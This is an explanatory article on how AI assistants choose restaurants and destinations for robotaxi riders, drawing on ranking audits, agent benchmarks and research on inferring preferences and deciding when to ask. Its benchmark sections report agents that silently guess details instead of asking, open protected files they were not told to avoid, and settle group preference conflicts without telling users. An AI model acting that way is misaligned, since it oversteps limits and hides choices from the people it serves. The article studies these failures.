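An assistant built on a language model may not rank options with an explicit formula. It can read search results and write a short list directly, and researchers then have to infer from its answers what counts as "best".

Pitenin asked the four systems 96 different questions, written for eight kinds of visitor, such as a couple planning a date or a family with children. Of the 4,776 venues in the two areas, 85.6% never appeared in any system's recommendations. Among venues with at least 50 ratings, the figure was still 72.6%. Each answer has room for only a handful of venues, so most will always miss out, and these figures alone don't show that the systems chose badly.

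A venue with its own website had nearly twice the odds of appearing in an answer, after Pitenin accounted for the other factors. Venues with more reviews, a listed price or more mentions on the web were also more likely to appear. Star ratings had no detectable effect on whether a venue appeared, but among the recommended venues, a higher rating improved the odds of being named first. In the example, restaurant A might never be scored, because a place with 20 reviews and no website is hard for these systems to find.

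These are correlations from two tourist areas, and Norly, the company that funded and ran the audit, discloses a competing interest. However, an experiment that Pitenin cites fits the same pattern. Baig and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models fixed sets of hotels to choose from, and a top guest rating raised a hotel's chance of selection by 31.6 percentage points. Ratings can strongly affect which candidate a model picks, even if they have little effect on which places become candidates.

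Giving models a verified list of candidates doesn't stop them from favouring the same options. When Chen and colleagues had models pick ten of 100 real venues for each of 320 user profiles, an average of 41.5% of the venues were never picked. Random picks would have covered practically all of them. The omissions don't necessarily show poor judgement, because a perfectly consistent judge of quality would leave out even more. However, the models left out a smaller share of venues in neighbourhoods with more Yelp reviews, which suggests that an area's online presence still matters when every candidate is on the list.

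A well-known business doesn't necessarily belong to a chain. Pitenin cites Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2024), who found that models favoured global and chain brands over local ones. In Chen and colleagues' restaurant simulation, however, heavy use of the models moved spending from chains and quick-service places to independents and full-service restaurants. Recommendations in Bali also extended beyond a few famous venues. The most recommended, Seniman Coffee in Ubud, received 1.9% of them, and the top 25 together received 28.5%.

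The profiles also changed the answers. The models picked venues for the highest-income users that cost more than twice as much per transaction as those they picked for the lowest-income users. The gap could reflect what each person can afford, so the researchers repeated the test with the same generous budget for everyone. The highest-income users still got venues that cost $13.30 more. An assistant that has guessed a passenger's income may therefore choose a different "best" taqueria before it has any information about that person's taste.

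Asking the same question twice often produces a different list. Pitenin measured the overlap between lists with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of places that appear on both by the number that appear on either. Two lists of five restaurants that share two, for example, have an index of 0.25. The index was 0.45 for Gemini, 0.40 for Perplexity, 0.29 for ChatGPT and 0.22 for Claude. Rewording the question without changing its meaning lowered the overlap further, to 0.19 for Perplexity. The systems also disagreed with one another, and only eight venues were in the top 20 of all four.

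Some variation in an assistant's recommendations is harmless when several restaurants are about equally good, and a person who sees a list can still compare the options. But if the assistant sends a car to the first restaurant listed, the passenger gets whichever one happened to come up first that time. A fixed scoring rule would at least give the same answer on the same data, and the passenger could ask to see the rule.

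### From the restaurant to the kerb

Once the assistant has chosen a destination, the driving system needs a place to stop. The map pin may be in the middle of a building whose entrance is on another street, or in a shopping centre whose only legal drop-off area is at the far end. The assistant or the robotaxi service has to turn the pin into a point on the road where the car can stop and from which the passenger can walk to the door. A passenger with a bad knee may prefer an extra mile in the car to a longer walk.

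The point must also be inside the robotaxi's service area, which the assistant should check before scoring the restaurants. Suppose B is just outside the boundary. An assistant that ranks by the shrunken ratings and checks the boundary last will choose B, then either report a failure or leave the passenger at the edge of the area with a long walk. Checking first excludes B, so C ranks highest with 4.44, even without a penalty for distance. If the database measured the three miles in a straight line, the assistant should also check the road distance before scoring.

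### Tests of the whole errand

Even if each step usually works, errors can add up over a complete errand. He, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *VitaBench* for Meituan, a Chinese company that delivers food and sells local services. Their 400 tasks, based on real users' requests, covered food delivery, in-store services such as dining, and travel booking. The agents had 66 software tools and dealt with a user simulated by another language model, which revealed some requirements only when asked. Each task mixed suitable options with decoys that broke one requirement, for instance by being more than 500 metres away. An agent passed only if it met every requirement.

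The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, succeeded on 30% of attempts at the 100 tasks that combined different services. It completed 61% of these tasks at least once in four tries, but only 6% on all four. Agents did better on in-store tasks than on deliveries, probably because in-store tasks involved fewer separate points to reason about, even though they had about three times as many options. By this logic, "best Mexican food within 3 miles" gets harder when the passenger adds a vegetarian friend, a budget and a deadline, even though each addition shortens the list of restaurants.

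Scores for later models depend heavily on who ran the test. Meituan repeated it with a stricter grader for its *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), and also made a version with noise like that of real services. A month later, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* reported much higher scores for the same models, but not the settings that might explain the difference.

| Model | Meituan, January 2026 | Meituan, with added noise | Alibaba, February 2026 |
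|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.5% | 20.8% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.5% | 20.3% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.3% | 19.0% | 38.2% |

The two companies disagree on which model is best, so a score from one can't serve as a baseline for the other. But noise lowered each of these models' scores by at least a fifth, according to Meituan's own figures. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

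Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the requests less explicit in *VitaBench 2.0*. They created 56 users with more than 2,000 preferences between them, such as avoiding spicy food because of a stomach condition, and scattered the evidence through old conversations, orders and searches. Some preferences changed over time. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average success rate of 50% when it could read a user's whole history. It passed 66% of tasks at least once in four tries and 34% on all four. Its average fell to 45% when it had to rely on stored notes and to 43% when it had to retrieve past records.

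Claude models averaged only 51% even when the researchers told them what each user preferred, so finding the preferences was only part of the difficulty. The users and their histories were artificial, and a simulated user can't judge a meal, so the test measures whether an agent respected known preferences, not whether it found the best meal. Still, agents often fell back on a highly rated or popular option when the user's history pointed to something else, and that mistake is relevant to the taquerias.

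## Learning what this person would want

A formula that uses only ratings and distance sends every passenger to the same taqueria. To choose for one passenger, the assistant also has to estimate that person's taste. It can use their stated preferences, which are what they say they want, such as "somewhere quiet, not too spicy". It can also use their revealed preferences, which are what they seem to want based on past choices, such as a year of dinners at noisy places with very hot salsa.

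*The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter on AI agents in markets by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, gives two reasons why an agent may not learn what someone wants. First, the person may have difficulty articulating it. Nobody could practicably rank the whole Netflix catalogue for an agent, even if they had a complete ranking in their head, and a passenger may not think to mention a bad knee. Second, the agent may misinterpret what the person did say, for example by taking "not too spicy" to rule out all Mexican food. A better language model would help an agent interpret that request, but it wouldn't supply information the passenger left out.

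Both problems grow with the number of things the person cares about. A home seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, so an agent has to learn only one trade-off. A home buyer may care about the commute, schools, safety, layout, style and resale value, and small errors about each can add up. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect people to delegate decisions like the seller's more readily. Choosing a restaurant involves many preferences, as buying a house does, but a mistake matters much less.

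### Thirteen lotteries and a written prompt

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two kinds of evidence directly. They first had 267 US adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a certain payment and a chance of a larger one. Each subject then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them, and could consult their 13 choices while writing it. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs. The researchers gave one AI agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, the subject's first 13 choices and another only the prompt. A bonus payment depended on a lottery that either the subject or one of the agents had chosen, so subjects had a reason to write a useful prompt.

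The agent with the choices correctly predicted 74% of the later decisions, and the agent with the prompt predicted 71%, a difference of less than half a question out of 13. But an agent with no information about the subject got 65% right, so the choices added nine percentage points and the prompt added six.

Two choices were enough to match the prompt if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to expose inconsistencies. Two choices from the easy pairs, where one lottery was plainly better, reached only 68%. By the same logic, an assistant learns little when a rider picks the only good restaurant on a street, and more when the rider chooses between two good ones.

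The subjects' prompts seem to have left out useful information. When Claude wrote a prompt from each subject's 13 choices, an agent using it predicted 73% of later decisions, about as many as the agent given the choices themselves. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, while the subjects' averaged 239. A written prompt can therefore carry nearly all the useful information in the choices, but Claude had to see the choices to write it. Agents using prompts by GPT-5.4 predicted only 71%, no better than with people's own prompts, so having an AI write the prompt doesn't reliably improve predictions.

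Results varied widely from person to person. Choices worked better for 46% of subjects and prompts for 28%, with the rest tied. Choices had the biggest advantage among people who often departed from expected utility theory, the standard account of consistent choice under risk. For example, someone might prefer a certain prize to a larger one that is only likely, then switch when both chances shrink by the same factor. Each additional pattern of this kind lowered accuracy by 4.1 points with prompts but only 2.6 with choices. People with more complicated preferences may find them harder to put into words.

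Subjects also had to pick which of the two agents would decide for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, a share not statistically distinguishable from chance. An app that asks riders whether to rely on their history or their instructions may therefore get an answer that makes its recommendations worse.

An assistant could use both a person's request and their past choices, but it would need a rule for when they conflict. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed it 49% of the time. If a rider asks for somewhere quiet but usually goes to loud places, the choice of restaurant may depend on which company's model the assistant runs on.

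### From lotteries to dinner

A lottery has a few features, and the subjects saw all of them on the screen. The later pairs also closely resembled the earlier ones. A past dinner has dozens of features, and the assistant has no record of most of them or of the other restaurants the person considered. Past choices should therefore be less informative about dinner than about lotteries. But people also have more to describe when they ask for a restaurant, so their prompts may get worse too. Ellis and Huang leave choices with more dimensions to future research, and their three-point gap isn't an estimate for restaurants.

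Some facts are much easier for a person to state than for an assistant to infer from past choices. "I'm allergic to peanuts" takes one sentence, whereas a hundred dinners without peanuts could reflect an allergy, a dislike or chance. An assistant that treated the allergy as a tendency could also do serious harm. What people say is therefore the better source for hard constraints and for anything unusual about the current request.

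The experiment counted a prediction as correct if it matched what the subject later chose. If someone keeps ordering fast food and regretting it, an assistant could predict every order correctly and still not give them what they want. Both kinds of evidence also depend on the person already having a preference, and someone who has never tried mole may not have one about it.

### Differences in how well people give instructions

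Two passengers with the same taste can end up at different restaurants because one of them gives better instructions. Imas, Lee and Misra isolated this effect in *Agentic Interactions* (2026) by giving everyone the same goal. Participants wrote instructions for AI agents that bargained over a used Toyota Camry, and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting them. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the two sides were dividing $4,000. The researchers paid participants according to how much of that their agents won.

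The results varied at least as much as when people bargained themselves. A numerical representation of the instructions' text explained 63% of the variation in outcomes, and the writers' personal characteristics explained about 17%. Better AI models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and suggest it could become a new source of inequality.

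Describing a negotiating strategy takes more skill than describing what to have for dinner, so the differences may be smaller for restaurant requests. Learning from past trips could narrow them further, since it doesn't depend on how well a rider writes. In the lottery experiment, choices had less of an advantage over prompts among subjects who were comfortable with AI, which fits this idea.

### Why more dimensions make errors worse

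*Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) models mathematically what happens when an imperfect AI stand-in searches on a person's behalf, with dating as the main example. Each person is a point in a space with one dimension per personality trait, and the best match is the nearest person. A person's AI clone is the same point with a random error added in every dimension. A platform can compare the clones of an unlimited number of candidates, while someone who searches in person meets only a few but judges each one correctly.

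With one trait and small errors, a person needs to meet 17 candidates to do better than the platform, but two are sufficient when there are enough traits. Nearly everyone is then far from the person and at a similar distance, so the clone that looks closest does so mostly because of chance errors. This resembles the optimiser's curse in restaurant ratings, except that the errors are about the person as well as the options. In a simulation with 10,000 candidates, meeting two people became better than using the platform once there were about 150 traits.

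Liang's result holds only when many traits matter and they can't be predicted from one another. Taste in restaurants is probably simpler, since someone who likes one quiet place with table service will often like another. A diner also can't judge a restaurant perfectly by looking through the door. Still, the model suggests that an assistant's designers should focus on reducing the clone's errors, since that keeps improving the match, while adding any number of candidates brings only a limited benefit.

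### What ten dinner trips reveal

Bayesian inference is the standard way to learn a taste from choices. The assistant starts with a prior, the probability it gives to each possible taste before seeing any choices. The likelihood is the probability that a person with a given taste would make the choices it observed. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the results add up to 100% gives the posterior, the assistant's updated belief:

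P(taste | choices) ∝ P(choices | taste) × P(taste)

Suppose a rider has taken ten trips to dinner, seven to places with counter service and three to places with table service. The assistant starts by treating three possible tastes as equally likely. The chance of choosing counter service is 80% for a rider who prefers it, 50% for one who doesn't care, and 20% for one who prefers table service. The last column shows the result if a friend chose four of the counter trips and the assistant leaves them out.

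| Possible taste | Prior | Posterior from all ten trips | Posterior without the friend's four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes counters | 33% | 63% | 17% |
| No preference | 33% | 37% | 66% |
| Prefers table service | 33% | 0.2% | 17% |

This can change which restaurant the car chooses. Say taqueria B has table service and C has a counter, with scores of 4.56 and 4.44 after shrinking. If counter service adds 0.3 stars for someone who likes it and subtracts 0.3 for someone who doesn't, the ten trips raise C's expected score to 4.63, and the car goes to C. Without the friend's four trips, the adjustment is zero and the car goes to B.

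A history of about this length appears to contain useful information. *Estimating Heterogeneous Consumer Preferences for Restaurants and Travel Time* (Athey, Blei and colleagues, 2018) used phone locations to study 106,889 lunches by 9,188 people in the San Francisco Bay Area, about 12 each. Its model estimated each restaurant's popularity and hidden characteristics, along with each person's taste for those characteristics and willingness to travel. On lunches held back for testing, the restaurant the person chose was among the model's top five 35% of the time, compared with 11% for a standard model that gave everyone the same tastes. Some of these lunches were presumably repeat visits, which are easier to predict than visits to new restaurants.

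The model also separates taste from convenience. A 1% increase in distance lowered the chance of a visit by about 1.5% for Mexican restaurants and 1.3% for Japanese ones. A rider who often eats lunch at the taqueria next to the office may go there only because it is close.

Language models don't always make these inferences well on their own. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested models by having them recommend one of three flights to a simulated user, then showing them which one the user preferred. A program that did the exact Bayesian calculation improved from 58% accuracy after one round to 81% after five. Most of the language models, from 2024 and 2025, barely improved after the first round, and none finished above 58%. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models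 often assume that everyone wants the cheapest option.

Training three of the smaller models to copy the Bayesian program's guesses, including its wrong ones, raised their final accuracy to between 68% and 76%, compared with between 53% and 62% from training on the right answers. Unlike the right answers, the program's guesses show how confident an assistant should be at each stage.

### Treating behaviour as evidence of a goal

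*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models assistance as a game in which a person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The machine has to infer this from the person's behaviour. If someone makes coffee every morning, the machine should learn to bring them coffee, not to seek coffee for itself.

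The person also has a reason to teach the machine. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, they would make two paperclips. But the machine might infer a strong preference for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8, when 50 of each would be worth 50. If the person makes one of each and the machine responds by making 50 of each, the person gives up 0.04 now and gains 3.2 later.

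A rider's history contains little teaching of this kind, because the rider took those trips to have dinner, not to teach the car. A comment such as "I only went for the patio" could be as informative as several more trips. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) extends the theory to preferences that people express in conversation and change as they go. It argues that agents built on language models don't reliably track their uncertainty about what the user wants, and proposes having them maintain explicit hypotheses about the user's goals.

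### How the trips can mislead

The first problem is that a trip record shows where the car stopped, which may not be where the rider ate. In 2014, Uber's data team tried to work out riders' destinations in San Francisco from their drop-off points. Choosing the nearest address was right only 44% of the time. The team raised this to 74% by combining the distance and time of day with a prior based on the rider's own past destinations, those of other Uber riders and the popularity of local businesses. The rider's own history wasn't enough, because it gave zero probability to anywhere they hadn't already been.

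A friend's choice is harder to detect. If the friend would have picked the counter whatever the rider wanted, the trip is equally likely whatever the rider's tastes are, so it shouldn't change the posterior. Agreeing to go still shows that the rider didn't hate the idea, but not much more. *Can large language models interpret unstructured chat data on dynamic group decision-making* (2026) uses language models to read group chats about choosing a restaurant and classify who insists on a preference and who gives way. A ride-hailing company would normally have a record of the trip but not the chat.

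Simple instructions to an assistant can make this worse. One baseline prompt in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) tells a model to assume that a user prefers whatever they frequently chose, and to ignore passing details such as dates and times. An assistant following it would count all seven counter trips and ignore the dates, which might have shown that four of them fell on the friend's regular Thursday.

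In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested how misleading choices affected trained models from the flight experiment. Making one of a user's five choices random did not significantly change how often the models agreed with the exact calculation, but making three random caused them to agree less often. The friend's four trips could be more misleading than random ones, because they all suggest the same preferences.

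The flight experiments also assumed that tastes stay the same, so the order of the choices shouldn't matter. Shuffling them made no difference to the trained models. Order does matter for a rider who ate carnitas until June and then stopped eating meat. An assistant can give recent trips more weight, but then it has less evidence about tastes that haven't changed.

An assistant may mistake an expensive birthday dinner for an ordinary preference, or apply the rider's ordinary preferences to the next birthday. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) found the second error in several mid-sized models, even though the models could often tell that a preference didn't apply. On one test, Gemma 4 31B rejected 99% of the irrelevant preferences when asked only which ones were relevant, but it still used them when asked to write a response, scoring 9.44 out of 10 for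 leakage.

When the model labeled each preference before answering, the score fell to 1.83. But the model then rejected 36% of the preferences it should have applied, up from 12% when it only had to label them. An assistant that correctly ignores a rider's preference about counters on a birthday may also wrongly ignore that the rider doesn't eat meat.

### Several riders in one car

When several people share a car, the assistant may have a history only for the one whose account they are using. Even complete information about everyone wouldn't determine where the car should go. Suppose three riders would rate destination B at 9, 9 and 2 out of 10, and all three would rate destination C at 6. B has the higher total, 20 against 18, but C is better for the least happy rider.

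*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the assistant's task as maximising a weighted sum of the users' benefits, within limits on what it may do and share. With equal weights, the assistant would choose B. Someone still has to set the weights, and the paper leaves the general problem of combining different people's preferences to future work.

Language models tend to choose how to combine people's preferences without mentioning that choice. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) tested models on groups with conflicting preferences and found that they typically made one recommendation without first asking which method to use. When the instructions reserved that decision for the users, the models overwhelmingly left it to them. When the instructions delegated it to the models, they decided, but not always in the same way. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen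 3.6 Plus chose different options for the same group.

### The privacy cost of a long history

Learning someone's taste in restaurants means collecting information about much more than restaurants. Athey and colleagues studied people who had agreed to share their locations through phone apps. The data did not include names, but the researchers could still estimate where each person usually spent weekday mornings, which for many would be their workplace. Uber's model used trips to places such as riders' homes and offices. Its list of popular businesses included health services, so the method that identifies a taqueria from a drop-off point could also identify a clinic.

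*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) showed ChatGPT users what a model could infer about them from their own conversations. Whether they found an inference acceptable depended on what it was, how the system produced it, whether the platform kept it and where it went next. A rider might be happy for an assistant to infer their diet and use it to choose a restaurant, but not to announce it to colleagues in the car or pass it to an insurer.

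A rider who deletes their history also gets a worse guess about what they want. Athey and colleagues' predictions improved markedly for people who ate out often. However, Ellis and Huang found that each additional choice helped less than the one before, so a short history of informative choices might provide much of the benefit. Liang identifies a different problem, which affects the candidates a platform chooses among. When the platform has better data about one group than another, it favours that group even if both are equally compatible with the person searching. A self-driving car may therefore never take the rider to a taqueria it has little data about.

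In principle, the assistant could delete the trips and keep only what it learned from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in their game, a machine can act optimally using only the current situation and its current belief about what the person wants. They assume that preferences stay fixed and that the machine has the right model of how people choose. In practice, summaries lose information. In VitaBench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with stored notes than with the user's full history. The belief alone can also be sensitive if it implies a religion or an illness. And if the assistant had kept only its 63% estimate that the rider likes counters, it could not have removed the effect of the friend's four trips once the rider explained them.

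## When to ask a question and when to act

A long history of trips can make an assistant fairly confident about what a rider wants, but rarely certain, so it has to decide whether to act on its best guess or ask. If it asks too rarely, it will send people to the wrong restaurant, but if it asks too often, the rider ends up doing the work they wanted to hand over.

### The value of asking

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treated the choice between asking and acting as a calculation. Its example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in their calendar. For each message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability and the benefits and drawbacks of each option, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

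If the only choice is between acting and doing nothing, Horvitz's equations imply that the program should act when the probability that the user wants the action is above a threshold:

p* = L / (G + L)

G is what the user gains from the action if they want it, and L is what they lose if they don't. Suppose an assistant could order a car without being asked. If a wanted car saves the rider $2 worth of trouble (G) and an unwanted one costs them $6 (L), the assistant should order the car only if it is more than 75% sure the rider wants it.

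Asking the user a question is a third option. Its value is how much the answer is expected to improve the assistant's choice. The assistant should ask when this value outweighs the burden of interrupting the user.

Suppose a rider asks for the best Mexican food within 3 miles, and the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance they want a quick taco counter and a 30% chance they want a sit-down dinner. The right kind of restaurant is worth $10 to the rider and the wrong kind is worth $2. If the assistant sends the car to the counter without asking, the expected value is 0.7 × $10 + 0.3 × $2, or $7.60. If it asks and gets a correct answer, the value is $10, so asking is worth up to $2.40.

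In a two-way choice like this, the value of asking is the chance that the best guess is wrong, multiplied by the loss from a wrong guess. The table varies one or two of the numbers at a time.

| Situation | Expected value of acting | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 70% sure | $7.60 | $2.40 |
| 95% sure, thanks to the rider's history | $9.60 | $0.40 |
| 70% sure, but the rider can correct a wrong start on the way at a loss of $3 | $9.10 | $0.90 |
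| 95% sure, with the same chance to correct | $9.85 | $0.15 |
| 95% sure, with ten times as much at stake | $96.00 | $4.00 |

If an interruption costs the rider $1, the assistant should ask only in the first and last cases. An assistant that followed a simple rule such as "ask when less than 80% sure" would get two of the five cases wrong. It would ask an unnecessary question when the rider can easily correct the car, and it would fail to ask before an anniversary dinner because it is 95% sure.

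These figures assume that the rider answers correctly. If the answer is right only 90% of the time, the question is worth $1.60. At 70% it is worth nothing, because the assistant's own guess is just as good. Some questions are worthless even with a perfect answer, such as asking what kind of place the rider prefers when only one taqueria is still open.

Some interruptions are also more disruptive than others. Horvitz recommends considering what the user is paying attention to and sometimes waiting for a less distracting moment. A question is less disruptive for a robotaxi passenger looking out of the window than for a Tesla driver supervising the car at a busy junction.

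A real assistant has to estimate all of these numbers. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model do most of the estimating. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and drafts several questions, each with a fixed set of answers. It predicts how likely each answer is and how that answer would change its probabilities. From this it calculates how much each question would improve its choice on average, subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks the best question if the result is positive. It repeats the process after each reply.

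Dong and colleagues tested this method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty per question. In one alternative, the model kept asking questions until its confidence passed a threshold, but the best threshold depended on both the task and the penalty.

The method still needs someone to set the penalty for asking a question and the value of each outcome. It also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful mainly because it leads to another. For example, the answer to "Is anyone joining you?" may not change the choice of taqueria, but it could prompt a question about what the friend eats, and that answer might change the choice.

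### Searching, asking or driving on

Sometimes the assistant can find the answer without interrupting anyone. The rider's calendar might show a concert at eight, which would strongly suggest that the rider wants quick tacos. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that needs one missing piece of information to finish a task. In each period, the agent can search the records or do work that doesn't depend on the missing information. It can also submit a question to a person who is available only some of the time.

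Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. After k failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is:

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

Here p is the initial probability that the answer is in the records, and α is the chance that one search finds it if it is there. If p is 60% and α is 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and 2% after five.

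For an agent with no other work to do, the best policy sets one threshold for how many searches should fail before it asks the person a question, and another for how many should fail before it stops searching while it waits for a reply. The thresholds differ because searching can save the person from being interrupted only if the agent hasn't asked yet.

In an example with the same p and α, Wang and colleagues assign a penalty of 1 to each period of delay, 1 to the person's time to answer, and 0.1 to each search. The person is available half the time. If the penalty for interrupting is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask immediately. If it is 3, the agent should ask after one failed search, and if it is 8, after three.

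While the agent waits for a reply, it has already interrupted the person, so the interruption no longer affects whether it should keep searching. A successful search would save the person's answering time and an average of two periods of waiting, worth 3 in total. Searching is therefore worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above 3.3%, so the agent should stop after five failures. If it finds the answer before the person replies, it withdraws the question.

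Wang and colleagues show that an agent should sometimes ask sooner when it has other work to do. In one example, a single search reveals whether the records contain the answer, and there is a 50% chance that they do. An agent with no other work should search first. An agent with one unit of other work should ask immediately, then do that work if the person is available to answer and search if they aren't. This raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, but it lowers the total cost, because the reply arrives while the agent is doing work it had to do anyway, which a search would have delayed.

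A car can similarly set off toward a group of possible destinations. Suppose the routes to taqueria B, which has table service, and taqueria C, which has a counter, share the first 0.9 miles. The car can leave at once while the screen shows the question "Counter or table service?" At 15 miles an hour, the rider has more than three minutes to answer before the routes split. If the assistant finds the concert in the calendar before then, it can remove the question.

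Unlike in the model, the car keeps driving while the assistant searches, so the assistant should usually take a quick look at the calendar before asking a question, though it shouldn't spend the whole three minutes reading old messages. The model also assumes that every answer is correct and that the task can't end without one, but if the rider doesn't reply, the car can still go to the likelier restaurant. If B and C are in opposite directions, setting off already means guessing between them.

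A rider may have other assistants waiting for answers, such as one planning a holiday and one buying a present. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking based on each task alone always identifies the question to answer first. An urgent question can sometimes wait because its assistant has a good chance of finding the answer itself, while another task can't continue without the person. In 864 simulated cases, their method for coordinating such questions cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules.

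### How often assistants ask

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a test from Apple and Ohio State University published in October, measures whether AI models ask questions at the right times. It distinguishes inferable details, which the assistant can recover from the user's history, from ask-only details, which only the user can supply. In "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the restaurant is inferable, but the time and the number of people are ask-only.

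The researchers wrote 130 vague requests for a fictional user with 3,051 past events across 26 phone apps. Seven models received the full history and could question a simulated user, who answered only what they asked.

Claude Opus 5 did best. It completed 91.6% of the required actions, such as making a reservation, but only 47.7% of whole tasks, which also required every personal detail to be right. It got 76% of the inferable details right and 51% of the ask-only ones. It asked about only 44% of the ask-only details, and the other models asked about 11% to 26%. Between 23% and 40% of the models' requests for information were unnecessary or repeated.

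Some of the errors were silent guesses, where the model noticed a missing detail but chose a value without asking. In its reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking and then settled on a guess. Others were silent defaults, where the model never noticed there was a choice. For example, one agent booked a round trip on whatever dates the app had already filled in. Calculating the value of asking could prevent only the silent guesses, because the model has to notice a choice before it can estimate the chance of getting it wrong.

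A longer history helped with inferable details but hardly helped with ask-only ones. As Qwen3.8-27B received more history, the share of ask-only details it asked about fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. A record of a hundred past trips to taquerias may make an assistant less likely to ask how many people are coming tonight, even though the record doesn't contain the answer.

Ning and colleagues then added a clarification phase for two models. Before acting, each model had to look for gaps that the history couldn't fill and ask the user about them.

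| Measure | Claude Sonnet 5 | With clarification phase | Qwen3.8-27B | With clarification phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks completed | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
| Ask-only details it asked about | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
| Share of requests that were necessary | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |
| Messages to the user per task | 0.24 | 1.37 | 0.21 | 0.84 |

With the extra phase, Sonnet 5 completed more tasks than Opus 5 did without it, but more than half of its requests were unnecessary. It sent about eight extra messages for each additional task it got right. If a correct result is worth $8 more than a wrong one, as in the taco example, the phase is worthwhile when a message costs the user less than about $1.

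The test probably exaggerates how often using a default without asking fails. For details a model could learn only by asking, the researchers chose answers that differed from the app's default where possible, so that a model couldn't succeed by luck. In real life, an assistant that always books a table for two will often be right.

### Missing goals and missing limits

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that assistants ask more often when they can't continue without an answer. The study used 48 office and computing tasks, each with a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran five models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context), for a total of 20,160 runs. Nobody replied to the assistants' questions.

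| Instructions | Finished the task | Finished it within the intended constraints | Asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | Not compared |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

When the instructions left out the goal, most agents didn't finish, and agents asked a question in nearly a third of the runs. When the instructions left out the constraints, agents finished as often as they did with complete instructions, but in every finished run the agent broke a rule it hadn't received.

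The 0% partly results from the design. In one scheduling task, the complete version banned agents from opening protected files. The version with missing constraints dropped the ban and told agents to use any validation material that appeared useful, but the grader still enforced the ban. A cautious agent might have avoided a file described as a "complete validation packet", but the instructions encouraged agents to open it.

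An assistant that asks questions only when it gets stuck will miss limits that the rider forgot to mention. If a rider doesn't say that a friend is vegetarian, the assistant can, without getting stuck, book a table at a restaurant that specializes in pork. It could instead check a short list of common limits, such as diet, budget and party size, before it commits to a restaurant.

Huang and colleagues also estimated how much the agents' questions could have helped. They replaced the result of each run that included a question with the same agent's average result when given complete instructions. This raised the success rate by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing but by 3.2 points when the constraints were missing, mainly because the agents asked questions in so few of those runs.

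How often agents asked questions depended heavily on the harness, the software around the model. Across the six incomplete versions, agents using the same models asked in 26.6% of runs with the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. The company that builds the harness therefore partly determines how often an assistant asks.

### Training assistants to ask better questions

Telling a model to look for gaps in a request makes it ask more questions, but many of the extra questions are unnecessary. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to choose its questions better. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid 1 to 15 details from each, and had another model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request for an image.

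The assistant then questioned a simulated user who knew the full description but was supposed to reveal only what the assistant asked about. It then wrote its own description, and its reward was the share of the hidden details in that description. The training therefore rewarded questions for how much they improved the result, which is close to the value of asking.

When the assistant could ask one question for each hidden detail, training raised the share of those details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so training had improved its questions but not its guesses.

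When the trained models could choose how many questions to ask, they asked fewer and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when the researchers fixed the number. Training with simulated users who lost patience didn't clearly help the models with impatient users.

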